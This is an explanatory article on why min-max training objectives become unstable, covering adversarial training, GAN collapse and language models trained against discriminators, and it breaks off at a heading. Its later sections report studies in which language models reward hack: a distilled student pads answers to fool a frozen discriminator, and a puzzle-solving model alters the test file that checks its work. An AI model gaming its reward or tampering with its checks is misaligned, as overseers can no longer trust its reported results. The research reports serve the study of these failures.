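# Training instability of min-max objectives at large language model scale

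## What is a min-max objective, and in what ways can training on one fail?

A min-max objective is a training goal in which a model adjusts its parameters to make a loss small while an adversary, working within set limits, adjusts something else to make the same loss large. The loss is a number that measures how badly the model does; for a language model, it is usually high when the model gave little probability to the word that actually came next. Researchers use min-max objectives when good average performance is not enough, for example when they want a classifier to withstand tampered inputs or a language model to handle every kind of text, not only the common kinds. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trace the idea to papers that the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1939 and 1945.

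Ordinary training minimises the mean loss over the data:

min over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ L(θ, zᵢ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, zᵢ for the i-th of n training examples and L for the loss. The usual name is empirical risk minimisation, or average-loss training. A min-max objective puts a maximum where the mean was:

min over θ of max over a in A of L(θ, a)

The letter a stands for what the adversary controls, and A for the set of choices it has. The inner maximisation finds the worst a for the current model, and the outer minimisation improves the model against it. In Mądry and colleagues' version, a is a small change to each input, so the maximum is taken separately for each example before the losses are averaged. This objective is attractive because if the loss is small at the worst allowed change, it is small at all of them. But training provides that guarantee only if it finds the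 worst change, or something close to it, and many of the problems with these objectives start when it doesn't.

### Three kinds of adversary

Training stability depends a good deal on what a is and how much of it is kept from one training step to the next.

The simplest adversary alters an input and keeps nothing from one training step to the next. Mądry and colleagues start from a random point near the original image, then repeatedly move it in the direction that raises the loss, pulling it back if it leaves the allowed region. They take 40 of these steps for MNIST (handwritten digits) and 7 for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). The model then takes one training step on the altered images, and the next attack on the same image starts from a new random point. Words can't be changed by small amounts, so the language model version alters embeddings, the vectors that represent words inside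 the network. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) applies it to GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter model. Its ten-step attack also starts from a random point and moves each embedding by at most 5 to 10% of the average embedding's length. The training loss mixes clean and attacked text.

A second sort of adversary holds a handful of weights. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, study distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which minimises the loss under the worst data distribution in a chosen set. In their group DRO the adversary can only shift weight among m predefined groups of data:

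min over θ of max over q of Σ q_g L_g(θ)

L_g is the average loss on group g, and the weights q_g are non-negative and sum to one. Their main experiments have four or six groups. The adversary's weights carry over between iterations, but there are few of them and their range is limited. Even so, Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, which picked the single worst group at each iteration, was unstable in some settings. They instead changed the weights gradually, raising them on groups with high loss.

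Finally, the adversary may itself be a trained network. The best-known case is the generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a discriminator learns to tell real data from a generator's outputs while the generator learns to fool it. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, built a similar setup from two copies of the language model Llama-3.1-8B. One copy corrupts steps in correct mathematical solutions, and the other judges whether each step is right. Training alternates between them, five updates at a time. Strictly speaking, this is not a min-max game, because one side's gain does not always equal the other's loss, but each network still trains against an opponent that keeps changing, as in a GAN.

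### Why solving the inner problem helps

Suppose the adversary finds its true maximum before every model step. The model is then minimizing a function of its own parameters alone, Φ(θ) = max over a of L(θ, a). By Danskin's theorem, if the loss is smooth and the worst choice a* is unique, the gradient of Φ is the gradient of L with respect to θ, with a held at a*. The model step is therefore ordinary gradient descent on Φ. This function is harder to minimize than an average loss, but it doesn't change as the model trains, so the model and adversary can't cycle around each other.

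Real networks break the theorem's assumptions, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledge, because their losses are not smooth everywhere and gradient ascent finds local maxima, not global ones. As empirical support for their method, they report that 100,000 restarts of the attack on each of several images gave tightly clustered final losses, and that the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training. This is decent evidence, but only for small image classifiers. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that a poorly solved inner problem can send the outer step in a misleading direction, and notes that practitioners generally stop the inner search early anyway. Latorre and colleagues, as summarised in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), also point out that when several altered inputs tie for worst, a step computed from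 only one of them can raise the worst-case loss.

The adversary does not have to solve its problem from scratch each time, as long as it keeps up with the model. In *Two-Timescale Gradient Descent Ascent Algorithms for Nonconvex Minimax Optimization*, Lin, Jin and Jordan (2024) prove that updating the two sides at different speeds efficiently reaches a point where Φ is flat. Their proof allows the model's side to be as irregular as a neural network, but requires the adversary's side to be concave (a single hill, with no false summits) over a bounded convex set. Group weights meet this condition exactly, because the loss is a linear function of them.

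A trained opponent lags behind its best response to the current model, and this is the main reason to expect cycling from it. Its loss has many local maxima, and training it to its best response before every model step would take far too much compute. It takes only a few steps instead, so its parameters are partly a response to an earlier version of the model. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Orthogonal Updates for the Win* that when an adversary drifts from its current best response, training becomes highly sensitive to the relative step sizes, and the wrong sizes lead to instability, oscillation or stagnation. The model corrects for an outdated opponent, the opponent then corrects for an outdated model, and the two can cycle indefinitely.

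### The game f(x, y) = xy

The smallest example of this has one number on each side. The model controls x and wants xy small; the adversary controls y and wants xy large. The solution is x = y = 0, where neither can gain by moving alone. With step size η, simultaneous gradient steps are

x′ = x − ηy and y′ = y + ηx

Squaring and adding gives x′² + y′² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²), because the cross terms cancel. Every step therefore multiplies the distance from the solution by √(1 + η²), whatever the starting point. At η = 0.1, the distance grows about 1.6 times in 100 steps and 145 times in 1,000, while the pair circles the solution about once every 63 steps. A smaller step slows the growth but doesn't stop it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021) recall in *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* that simultaneous steps diverge on games of this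 type at any constant step size. The failure comes from the method, since the example contains no random noise, bad data or bugs.

If the adversary instead updates after the model, using the model's new position, its step becomes y′ = y + ηx′. With these alternating steps, x² − ηxy + y² stays constant, so for any η below 2 the pair moves around a fixed ellipse. At η = 0.1 the ellipse is nearly a circle. Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018) prove in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* that the iterates grow under simultaneous updates and cycle endlessly within bounds under alternating ones.

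Training behaves differently again when the inner problem is fully solved before each move of x. Suppose y must stay between −1 and 1. The best y is then 1 or −1, matching the sign of x, so Φ(x) = |x|. The value of x moves towards zero in steps of η, then jumps back and forth within η of zero without forming an orbit.

The other remedy is to give each side a reason to stay put. Add a quadratic penalty to the game:

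f(x, y) = xy + (μ/2)x² − (μ/2)y²

The model now incurs a penalty for a large x, and the adversary for a large y. A simultaneous step multiplies the squared distance by (1 − ημ)² + η², which is below one exactly when η(1 + μ²) < 2μ. With η = 0.1 again and μ = 0.2, the two sides are 0.104 and 0.4, so the pair spirals inwards. With μ = 0.01 they are 0.10001 and 0.02, so the pair still spirals outwards, but more slowly than before.

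| Steps (η = 0.1) | μ | Distance after 100 steps | Distance after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 0 | 1.6 times the start | 145 times |
| Alternating | 0 | within about 5% of the start | within about 5% |
| Simultaneous | 0.01 | 1.5 times | 54 times |
| Simultaneous | 0.2 | 0.22 times | 0.0000003 times |
| Alternating | 0.01 | about 0.9 times | about 0.37 times |

In the last row, the penalty is too weak to stabilize simultaneous steps but strong enough to stabilize alternating ones. Cutting the step size below 0.02 stabilizes the simultaneous version at μ = 0.01, but even at the best step size it needs about 46,000 steps to reduce the distance tenfold, against about 117 at μ = 0.2. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that strong rotation forces simultaneous steps to be very small, and that alternation removes most of this handicap near a solution. Practical code usually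 alternates, so the simultaneous game is a somewhat pessimistic model of it.

The toy example also makes the penalty look more effective than it may be in practice, because the penalty pulls towards zero, which happens to be the solution. In real training nobody knows where the solution is, so a penalty strong enough to stop the cycling may also keep the players away from it.

Language model experiments use the same device under other names. Zhai and colleagues let an adversary alter the input embeddings of OPT models with 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and subtract from its objective a constant times the squared size of the alteration. With a large enough constant the adversary's problem has a single peak. All three of the optimisers they compared trained stably at every size. I would be wrong to call this a full pretraining test, however

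 stable the curves look: the wall-clock results cover 70 minutes, the 1.3-billion-parameter model's training loss was still near 6 and falling, and no run left the penalty out for comparison.

Juneja and colleagues give both of their networks a KL penalty, which penalises a model for moving its output distribution away from that of its starting version, and a bonus for keeping outputs varied. They argue that such games can cycle, behave chaotically or diverge without these terms. They derive steady convergence for an idealised game over output distributions that includes the terms, but do not claim to find the equilibrium in practice. They are right to be cautious. The cross terms cancel in the xy game because the two sides are exactly opposed, but they need not cancel in a game that is not zero-sum, where the penalty has to be large enough to outweigh them.

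### Oscillation, divergence and collapse

"Unstable" can describe at least three different events, including oscillation and divergence. Oscillation means that the two players' parameters or losses cycle instead of settling, as in the xy game with alternating updates. Divergence means that parameters, gradients or losses grow until the run is unusable, as in the same game with simultaneous updates. Divergence can also happen without an adversary. *MSign* (Ren, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes sudden gradient explosions in ordinary language model pretraining.

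Collapse is a lasting fall in the quality or diversity of a model's outputs during training. It can't occur in the xy game, which has no outputs. A generator that finds one answer its opponent accepts may go on to produce little else. This can happen while every gradient stays a reasonable size, so someone who watches only for exploding losses will miss it.

Poor generalisation on the worst group is one of two other problems often called instability. Sagawa and colleagues trained group DRO models that fitted every group in their training data almost perfectly but still did badly on the worst group at test time. The optimisation had worked, so a more stable optimiser would not have fixed the problem.

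The other problem is compute. A ten-step attack needs ten extra gradient computations for each batch, however smoothly training goes, whereas group DRO added less than 5% to Sagawa and colleagues' running time. Compute and instability are separate problems, but reducing one can worsen the other. Inner steps keep the adversary close to its maximum, so cutting them to save compute lets the adversary fall behind, and a slow, stable run can become a fast one that cycles.

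## What did image GANs show about unstable adversarial training?

Much of the evidence on unstable adversarial training comes from image GANs. The generator G turns random noise z into an image, and the discriminator D gives any image a probability of being real. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Networks*, gave the pair this objective:

min over G of max over D of E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

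E is the average over real images x in the first term and over noise in the second. The discriminator raises the total by giving real images high probabilities and generated images low ones. If both players could be any function, then at the solution the generator would reproduce the data distribution exactly and the discriminator would output one half everywhere. With neural networks, the objective is neither convex for the generator nor concave for the discriminator, so the classical convergence guarantees don't apply. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) therefore describes the training methods in use as practical, "not exact saddle solvers".

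### When the discriminator wins too easily

The generator never compares its images with real ones and learns only from the gradient that comes back through the discriminator. The size of this gradient depends on how confident the discriminator is. The discriminator's estimate of the probability that an image is real is D = 1/(1 + e^−s), where s is its raw score. The derivative of log(1 − D) with respect to s is −D, so if the discriminator gives a generated image a 0.001 probability of being real, the gradient it passes back is a thousandth of its maximum size. This happens mostly early in training, when generated images look nothing like real ones and are easy to reject.

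In *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) trained a GAN for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data, froze the generator, and trained a new discriminator from scratch against it. In the most extreme case, the generator's gradient shrank by five orders of magnitude within 4,000 discriminator iterations.

Solving the inner maximisation fully gives the generator a fixed function Φ to minimise, but for image GANs Φ may be almost completely flat. Real and generated images each occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, so the two sets may barely overlap. A perfect discriminator then separates them, and the objective stays at its maximum of zero whatever the generator does, so the generator neither cycles nor improves.

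To fix this, Goodfellow and colleagues had the generator minimise −log D(G(z)) instead. The derivative with respect to s is then −(1 − D), which has magnitude 0.999 in the example above. Goodfellow notes in his *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) that this change is a heuristic and that the game is no longer zero-sum. Arjovsky and Bottou argue that it replaces vanishing gradients with unstable ones.

### The Dirac-GAN

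Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, reduced a GAN to two numbers. The real data is a single point at 0, and the generator outputs a single point θ. The discriminator is a straight line through the origin, D(x) = ψx, and can adjust only its slope ψ. In their notation a high score marks a point as fake. The objective is f(ψθ) + f(0), with f(t) = −log(1 + e^−t), and gradient steps of size h are

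θ′ = θ − hψf′(ψθ) and ψ′ = ψ + hθf′(ψθ)

Near the solution θ = ψ = 0, these are the steps of the xy game at half the step size, because f′(0) = 1/2.

The generator starts at θ = 1 with a flat discriminator. The discriminator tilts upwards to score the fake point higher than the real one, and this slope pushes the generator left, towards 0. The slope keeps growing while θ is positive, so it is steepest when the generator reaches 0, the correct value, and the generator overshoots. The slope then starts to fall, but by the time it changes sign the generator is well to the left of 0, and the process repeats in the opposite direction. When θ is exactly 0, the discriminator's gradient is zero, so nothing flattens the slope. Even a generator that starts at 0 is therefore pushed away unless the slope is already zero.

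As in the xy game, the pair spirals outwards under simultaneous steps and cycles under alternating ones. Letting the discriminator learn faster did not help, because for any θ other than 0 a steeper slope is always better, so the discriminator has no best response to reach.

The popular Wasserstein GAN removes the logarithm and caps the discriminator's slope. The discriminator now has a best response, but it jumps from one cap to the other as θ crosses 0, and a discriminator that takes a fixed number of steps can't change that fast. Mescheder and colleagues show that this version does not generally converge, although it would if the discriminator trained to completion before each generator update. A later version penalises slopes that differ from one. It also fails to converge, because the discriminator's slope should end up at zero.

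Two remedies do work. One is instance noise: blur the real and generated points with random noise, so that they overlap and a steep discriminator makes costly mistakes. The other is a gradient penalty, which charges the discriminator (γ/2)ψ² for its slope. Near the solution, the behaviour then depends on two numbers:

λ = −γ/2 ± √(γ²/4 − f′(0)²)

For any γ above zero, both eigenvalues have a negative real part, so the generator and discriminator converge if the steps are small enough. With f′(0) = 1/2, a penalty of γ = 0.1 gives an inward spiral whose radius shrinks at a rate of only 0.05. At γ = 1 the rotation disappears and the rate rises to 0.5. Increasing the penalty further slows convergence again. At γ = 10 one of the two rates is only 0.025, because the discriminator is too flat to give the generator much gradient.

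The full-size version penalises the gradient of the discriminator's score with respect to the image. The R1 penalty averages the squared size of this gradient over real images, and R2 averages it over generated ones. Unlike a penalty that pulls parameters towards zero, R1 and R2 can be used without guessing where the solution lies, because a discriminator facing a perfect generator should have zero gradient on the data, whatever the data looks like.

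Mescheder and colleagues prove that general GANs converge with either penalty if training starts close enough to a solution and the generator can match the data. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, the generated images soon lost diversity when training had no penalty, while training with R1 was stable.

### BigGAN and the price of stability

*Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2018) provides the main evidence on scale. Its BigGAN models generate ImageNet pictures, by default at 128 × 128 pixels. The generator and discriminator both use spectral normalisation, which divides each weight matrix by a running estimate of its largest singular value, the most that the matrix can stretch any input. This limits how much a small change in a network's input can change its output.

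The table gives their results. A higher Inception Score is better, and images score higher when a standard classifier can label them confidently. The "extras" are three changes to the generator: shared class information across layers, noise fed into several layers and a mild weight penalty.

| Batch size | Parameters, both networks | Inception Score | Iteration of collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 81.5 million | 52.5 | none by 1,000,000 |
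| 1,024 | 81.5 million | 63.0 | none by 1,000,000 |
| 2,048 | 81.5 million | 76.9 | 732,000 |
| 2,048 | 173.5 million | 93.0 | 295,000 |
| 2,048, with extras | 71.3 million | 86.9 | 371,000 |
| 2,048, with extras | 158.3 million | 99.3 | 165,000 |

Larger batches and wider networks both greatly improved quality, but the runs that used them collapsed, and the scores come from checkpoints saved just before they did. It is less clear that large batches caused the collapses. The run that collapsed at iteration 732,000 had processed about 1.5 billion images, while the entire stable run at batch size 1,024 processed about 1 billion. The comparison for width is cleaner because the last two rows average eight runs each and differ only in width. The wider model lasted less than half as long.

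Collapse took a few hundred iterations, during which image quality fell from its best to its worst. Brock and colleagues searched weight, gradient and loss statistics for early signs of collapse and found the largest singular values of the weight matrices most informative. In a few generator layers, usually including the first, these values grew throughout training and exploded at collapse. But they crossed no consistent threshold beforehand, so they were a poor warning sign. Clamping the values stopped their growth but did not prevent collapse, so the growth was not the cause.

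More revealing tests restarted a run 10,000 or 20,000 iterations before its collapse, with a change to the training. When the generator was frozen, the discriminator stayed stable and its loss drifted towards zero. When the discriminator was frozen, the generator collapsed immediately, and the discriminator's loss, normally between 0 and 3, rose above 300. Lowering only the discriminator's learning rate also caused immediate collapse. These results fit the idea that training becomes unstable when the discriminator falls behind the generator. But extra discriminator steps either made no difference or delayed collapse while severely impairing training, so a discriminator that kept up was apparently necessary for stability but not sufficient.

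Brock and colleagues could prevent collapse, but doing so lowered the Inception Score. An R1 penalty of strength 10 made training stable and cut the score by 45%. At strength 1, the weakest in that comparison to avoid sudden collapse, the score still fell by 20%. Dropout, which randomly switches off part of the discriminator during training, also stabilised training but limited the score to 70. They got better models by letting runs collapse and keeping a checkpoint from before the collapse.

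Another result in the same paper suggests that large GANs are not bound to collapse. When Brock and colleagues switched from ImageNet to 292 million images from a much larger dataset, JFT-300M, models of up to 356 million parameters stayed stable for hundreds of thousands of iterations. The ImageNet discriminators had memorised their training data, classifying over 98% of training images correctly but only 50 to 55% of unseen ones, about as good as guessing. Stability seems to have depended on the amount of data as well as the size of the model.

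### GigaGAN and R3GAN

*Scaling up GANs for Text-to-Image Synthesis* (Kang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) reports that simply enlarging an existing design, StyleGAN2, made training unstable. A version 5.7 times larger had a Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) of 34.1, worse than the original's 29.9. FID measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better. The paper's own model, GigaGAN, reached about a billion parameters, with 652.5 million in a generator that produces small images from a text prompt and 359.1 million in a second network that enlarges them.

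Adding attention layers, which let distant parts of an image influence each other, often made training collapse. Kang and colleagues suspect that the usual dot-product attention is the cause, because it doesn't limit how sharply the output can change with the input. They replaced the dot product with a distance, reduced the attention layers' initial contribution and added weight decay. To give the generator more feedback, they had the discriminator judge images at several resolutions and added another discriminator built on a frozen copy of CLIP, a pretrained network that matches images to captions.

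GigaGAN's final generator trained for 1.35 million iterations, far beyond the point where the BigGAN runs collapsed. On a standard captioned-photo test, its FID was 9.09, against 9.62 for the diffusion model Stable Diffusion 1.5, and it generated each image in 0.13 seconds instead of 2.9. Kang and colleagues concede that its pictures looked worse than those of DALL·E 2, the leading commercial system they compared it with. They measured how each change affected image quality, but not stability, so it's hard to say which changes a billion-parameter GAN needs.

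Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, went the other way and removed most of the accumulated tricks. Their model, R3GAN, uses a relativistic loss:

min over G of max over D of E[f(D(G(z)) − D(x))]

The relativistic loss scores each generated image relative to a real one. Under the ordinary loss, a generator can succeed by moving all its images just across a single boundary between real and fake, even if they are all alike. Pairing removes that shortcut by giving every real image its own comparison. It doesn't stop the cycling, because in the Dirac-GAN the relativistic loss differs from the ordinary one only by a constant, so the gradients are identical. Huang and colleagues therefore add both R1 and R2.

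Huang and colleagues tested the combinations on images of 1,000 equally common kinds. With R1 alone, training diverged early under either loss, and no penalty strength from 0.1 to 100 helped with the relativistic loss. With both penalties, the generator produced 693 of the 1,000 kinds under the ordinary loss and all of them under the relativistic loss. They had also proved that R1 alone gives convergence close to the solution, but training starts far from it. Early on, generated images are far from real ones, and R1 does little to flatten the discriminator around them. In the failed runs, the discriminator's gradient exploded at the generated images.

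On faces at 256 × 256 pixels, R3GAN's FID was 2.75, against 3.78 for StyleGAN2. On ImageNet at 64 × 64, it reached 2.09 in a single pass, compared with 2.23 for EDM, a diffusion model that needs 79 passes. The ImageNet version has 211 million parameters across both networks and trained on a billion images, roughly three times as many as the widest BigGAN with extras had processed when it collapsed. So gradient penalties do not always harm results as much as they did for Brock and colleagues. However, R3GAN can't be compared directly with BigGAN, because it worked at a lower resolution, with a different architecture and with altered copies of the training images that make memorising harder.

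R3GAN still needed careful tuning. The penalty weight started at 0.05 on one dataset and 150 on another, and fell tenfold during each run. A common optimiser setting destabilised the ImageNet models, and one 16-bit number format severely impaired training where another worked. Applying the penalties only once every eight batches, a standard way to reduce computation, made training fail completely on the test with 1,000 kinds of image. Huang and colleagues report no repeated runs and did not test high-resolution ImageNet or large text-to-image models.

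Similar safeguards remain in use. In *LLM-Codec*, Chung, Chen and Lee (2026) fine-tuned a pretrained audio codec, which compresses speech into discrete tokens for a language model, using discriminators to evaluate the reconstructed sound. They trained only the discriminators for the first 10,000 of 25,000 steps. They also applied R1 every 16 steps, ran the discriminators in 32-bit precision, and paused adversarial updates for 500 steps whenever one loss term made up more than 99% of the total. They did not try training without these measures, so the measures may have been precautionary rather than necessary.

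### What a language model shares with an image GAN

An image generator outputs continuous pixel values, so the discriminator's gradient shows how to adjust each one. A language model picks tokens (words or pieces of words), and a tiny change to its parameters usually leaves the pick unchanged, so the gradient through that step is zero almost everywhere. Chung and colleagues had this problem where their codec passes tokens to a language model, so they used a discrete token in the forward pass and a smooth approximation when computing gradients. A text GAN needs a similar substitute, which adds a source of error that image GANs don't have. R1, R2 and instance noise also rely on inputs that can change slightly, so for text they would have to act on embeddings.

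Image GANs usually start from random weights, so the discriminator can easily tell generated images from real ones at first. A pretrained language model already produces text close to its data, which should make such an early imbalance less likely and brings training nearer to the conditions that the convergence proofs assume. This is an inference from the image results, and it gives little reason to expect fewer late failures, because BigGAN's runs collapsed when their images were at their best.

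The discriminator's starting point also matters. In an image GAN, it is usually as untrained as the generator, so the two improve together. A new discriminator paired with a pretrained model gives no useful feedback at first and could damage the model, which is why Chung and colleagues used a long warm-up. Starting the discriminator from a pretrained language model, as Juneja, Nathani and Wang did with their two copies of Llama, avoids that problem but makes the discriminator more likely to identify the generator's output too easily.

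Other risks apply more directly to language models. Most use the dot-product attention that Kang and colleagues suspected of causing collapse, and a large discriminator can memorise a small set of texts as easily as a small set of photographs. Fine-tuning sets are often small, unlike pretraining corpora, so BigGAN's unstable ImageNet runs may be a better guide to adversarial fine-tuning than its stable runs on JFT-300M.

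## What happens when a language model is trained against a discriminator?

Researchers began building GANs for text within a few years of the first image GANs, but for a long time the results were discouraging. Since late 2025, several groups have trained language models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters against discriminators that are also language models. Their experiments are the most direct evidence on whether the problems of image GANs carry over to text.

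### Learning without the discriminator's gradient

A text GAN can't train its generator as an image GAN does, because the discriminator's gradient can't pass back through the generator's choice of each word. SeqGAN, which Yu, Zhang and colleagues published in 2017, instead used reinforcement learning, with the discriminator's score as the reward. In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, receives a numerical reward for each, and learns to produce the highly rewarded ones more often.

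This works because the average reward changes smoothly even though each sampled text does not. If the generator produces the text y with probability π(y), and the discriminator gives it the reward R(y), then for a fixed discriminator

∇ Σ π(y)R(y) = E[R(y) ∇ log π(y)]

The average E is over texts that the generator samples. The generator can therefore learn by sampling a few texts and adjusting their probabilities in proportion to their scores, without any gradient from the discriminator. This method gives an estimate of the generator's gradient, called the policy gradient, which is right on average but noisy. A text discriminator often returns only one number for several hundred words, whereas an image discriminator returns a correction for every pixel. The generator also gets no information about texts it didn't sample. If one text in a hundred contains a particular improvement, a batch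 of eight will include no such text about 92% of the time.

Reinforcement learning deals with the missing gradient, but it doesn't change the min-max game, so training can still cycle. A generator that follows a noisy estimate of the gradient can overshoot just as the Dirac-GAN's generator did.

### Early text GANs against likelihood training

The alternative to GAN training was likelihood training, the ordinary next-word training of language models. *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia and colleagues, 2018) argued that comparisons between the two had to account for temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most likely words when it generates text. Lowering the temperature makes the text better but more repetitive, and raising it does the reverse. A GAN that has lost diversity can therefore look better than a likelihood-trained model at a standard temperature,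 even though lowering the likelihood-trained model's temperature would give it the same advantage. When Caccia and colleagues varied the temperature, likelihood training gave the better trade-off between quality and diversity on every metric they studied.

ScratchGAN, the model in *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019), narrowed the gap between text GANs and likelihood training. Its sentences were more locally consistent than those of earlier text GANs, and it did slightly better than likelihood training on one measure of the distance between real and generated text. The likelihood-trained model appeared more diverse on other metrics. Overall, ScratchGAN's text was slightly more consistent globally than the likelihood-trained model's, but somewhat less consistent locally.

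These comparisons measure text quality, not training stability, and a GAN can train smoothly and still produce worse text. Their results removed the incentive to put up with a difficult method. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026) point out in *Self-Generative Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* that early text GANs were small, so the comparisons are also a poor guide to current models.

### Generative Adversarial Distillation

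Discriminators have come back mainly for tasks in which good examples exist but likelihood training makes poor use of them. One such task is distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". When the teacher is a commercial model, its owner usually provides only its text, not its word probabilities. The standard approach is then to fine-tune the student on the teacher's answers, which gives it no practice at improving answers of its own. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, added a discriminator that compares the two models' answers. They call the method Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD), and its objective is

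max over G of min over D of E[−log σ(D(y_t) − D(G(x)))]

Here x is a prompt, y_t the teacher's answer, G(x) the student's answer and D a score, with σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^−s). The discriminator reduces the loss by scoring the teacher's answer above the student's, and the student increases it by narrowing the difference between the two scores. R3GAN's relativistic loss pairs real and generated images in the same way.

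In practice the student maximises its raw score, D(G(x)), which helps when the discriminator is confident. Under the objective as written, the student's signal is proportional to σ(D(G(x)) − D(y_t)), which is about a thousandth when the teacher's answer leads by 7 points. The original GAN had the same problem of a vanishing signal. Maximising the raw score removes this factor. Chi and colleagues train the student with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples eight answers to each prompt, subtracts their mean score from each score and divides by their standard deviation. Only the relative scores within the eight matter, so the student can still learn which answers are better when all of them score far below the teacher's.

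Chi and colleagues took 200,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations and collected answers from the teacher, GPT-5-Chat. They built the discriminator from a copy of the student, adding a layer that turns the model's internal state at the last token into a score. During one warm-up pass through the data, the student learned to reproduce the teacher's answers and the discriminator learned to tell the student's answers from the teacher's. Two adversarial passes followed. At each step the student answered a batch of prompts, GRPO updated it using the discriminator's scores, and the discriminator took a training step on the new pairs of teacher and student answers. A weak KL penalty, with a weight of 0.001, restrained the student. The run took about 2,400 steps, about 1,600 of them adversarial.

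The students were Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters and Llama models with 3 and 8 billion. GPT-4o rated every student higher after GAD than after standard distillation on all four test sets. On held-out prompts from the training source, the 14-billion-parameter student scored 50.0 before training, 50.6 after standard distillation and 52.1 after GAD, compared with 51.7 for the teacher.

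### Frozen and co-trained discriminators

Reinforcement learning with a learned reward usually trains the reward model once and then freezes it. Chi and colleagues tested this approach by warming up a student, training a discriminator on its answers for two passes, then freezing the discriminator and training the student against it. After about 300 steps, the student was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens, while the teacher's averaged about 330. This is reward hacking, since the student had found a way to score well without doing what the score was meant to measure. Chi and colleagues saw no such jump in length when the discriminator kept training alongside the student.

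A second experiment shows the process in more detail. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, combine a discriminator with a verifier, an automatic check such as a set of unit tests. Their method, VARL, gives an answer y the reward

R(y) = 1[y passes the check] × D(φ(y))

The first factor is 1 for an answer that passes and 0 otherwise, so an incorrect answer receives zero reward however natural it looks. D is the discriminator's probability that the answer came from a set of demonstrations, and φ selects or summarises the part of the answer that the discriminator reads.

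Damani and colleagues tested VARL on a puzzle that makes cheating easy. A Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters had to combine a few numbers to reach a target. It also returned the file that tested its solution, so it could alter the test. When the reward depended only on the test result, the model soon learned to cheat. With a KL penalty added, the cheating rate stayed above 96% at every penalty strength they tried. Under VARL, the rate rose briefly around step 30, then fell to about 1% by the end.

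They suggest that once cheating became common, the discriminator began to treat it as a sign of the model's work. A small calculation shows how this could happen. About 10% of the demonstrations, which came from another AI model, also cheated. Suppose the discriminator reads only whether an answer cheats, and that a share h of the model's passing answers do. The best possible discriminator then gives these probabilities:

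cheating answers: 0.1/(0.1 + h)
honest answers: 0.9/(1.9 − h)

At h = 0.02, cheating answers earn 0.83 and honest ones 0.48, so cheating becomes more common. At h = 0.5, cheating answers earn 0.17 and honest ones 0.64. A discriminator that is updated as the model changes will therefore discourage cheating whenever it is more common among the model's answers than among the demonstrations. But a discriminator frozen at h = 0.02 would keep giving cheating answers 0.83 even after the model did nothing but cheat, because it is accurate only for the model it was trained on, and training against it changes that model.

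The calculation is too simple to predict the final rate, which was well below 10%, but it explains why the same feedback can produce oscillation. If the discriminator reacts late, cheating continues to rise past the level at which it should have stopped being advantageous, and the correction may then push it too low. The rise and fall near step 30 could be one such oscillation that died out.

### Where the models oscillated

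Swings also appeared when Damani and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to write stories. The discriminator at first received each story in full and relied heavily on length to tell human stories from generated ones. The length of the model's stories then oscillated widely, and a language model judge rated them lower. Much like the single number in the Dirac-GAN, length is easy to detect, change, and push past the right value.

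Damani and colleagues removed the cue by having another model describe each story's plot, style and tone, and giving the discriminator only the description. Training became steadier and the judge's ratings rose. This is a practical remedy, but someone has to know which cue to hide.

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) describes a different kind of cycle. In its method, RARO, a single Qwen2.5 model both writes answers and acts as the critic, comparing its own answers with an expert's. Half of the critic's training examples normally come from a replay buffer, which stores all the answers the model has written so far. Without the buffer, the model cycled through a fixed set of tricks for fooling the critic, returning to old ones that the critic had forgotten. On a set of maths problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 35.4% without the buffer and 41.3% with it. Simply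 fine-tuning on the expert answers gave 35.7%, so adversarial training without the buffer brought no improvement over fine-tuning.

The buffer did not stop all oscillation. On maths problems with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, both roles' rewards were stable. On poetry with a 7-billion-parameter model, the rewards oscillated, and so did the score on held-out prompts, although it trended upwards. GPT-5 preferred the final model's poems to the expert's 25% of the time, compared with 5.9% after fine-tuning. It's hard to tell whether the larger model or the more subjective task caused the swings, because both changed at once. Cai and colleagues also suggest that some of the swings may have been harmless, since a poem can be good in several styles.

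All these swings stayed within bounds, and none of them ended a run. The closest report to a complete failure comes from Damani and colleagues, who wrote that Llama models "did not train stably" without a KL penalty. They were describing their reinforcement learning in general, so the discriminator may not have been the cause.

### Keeping the two sides matched

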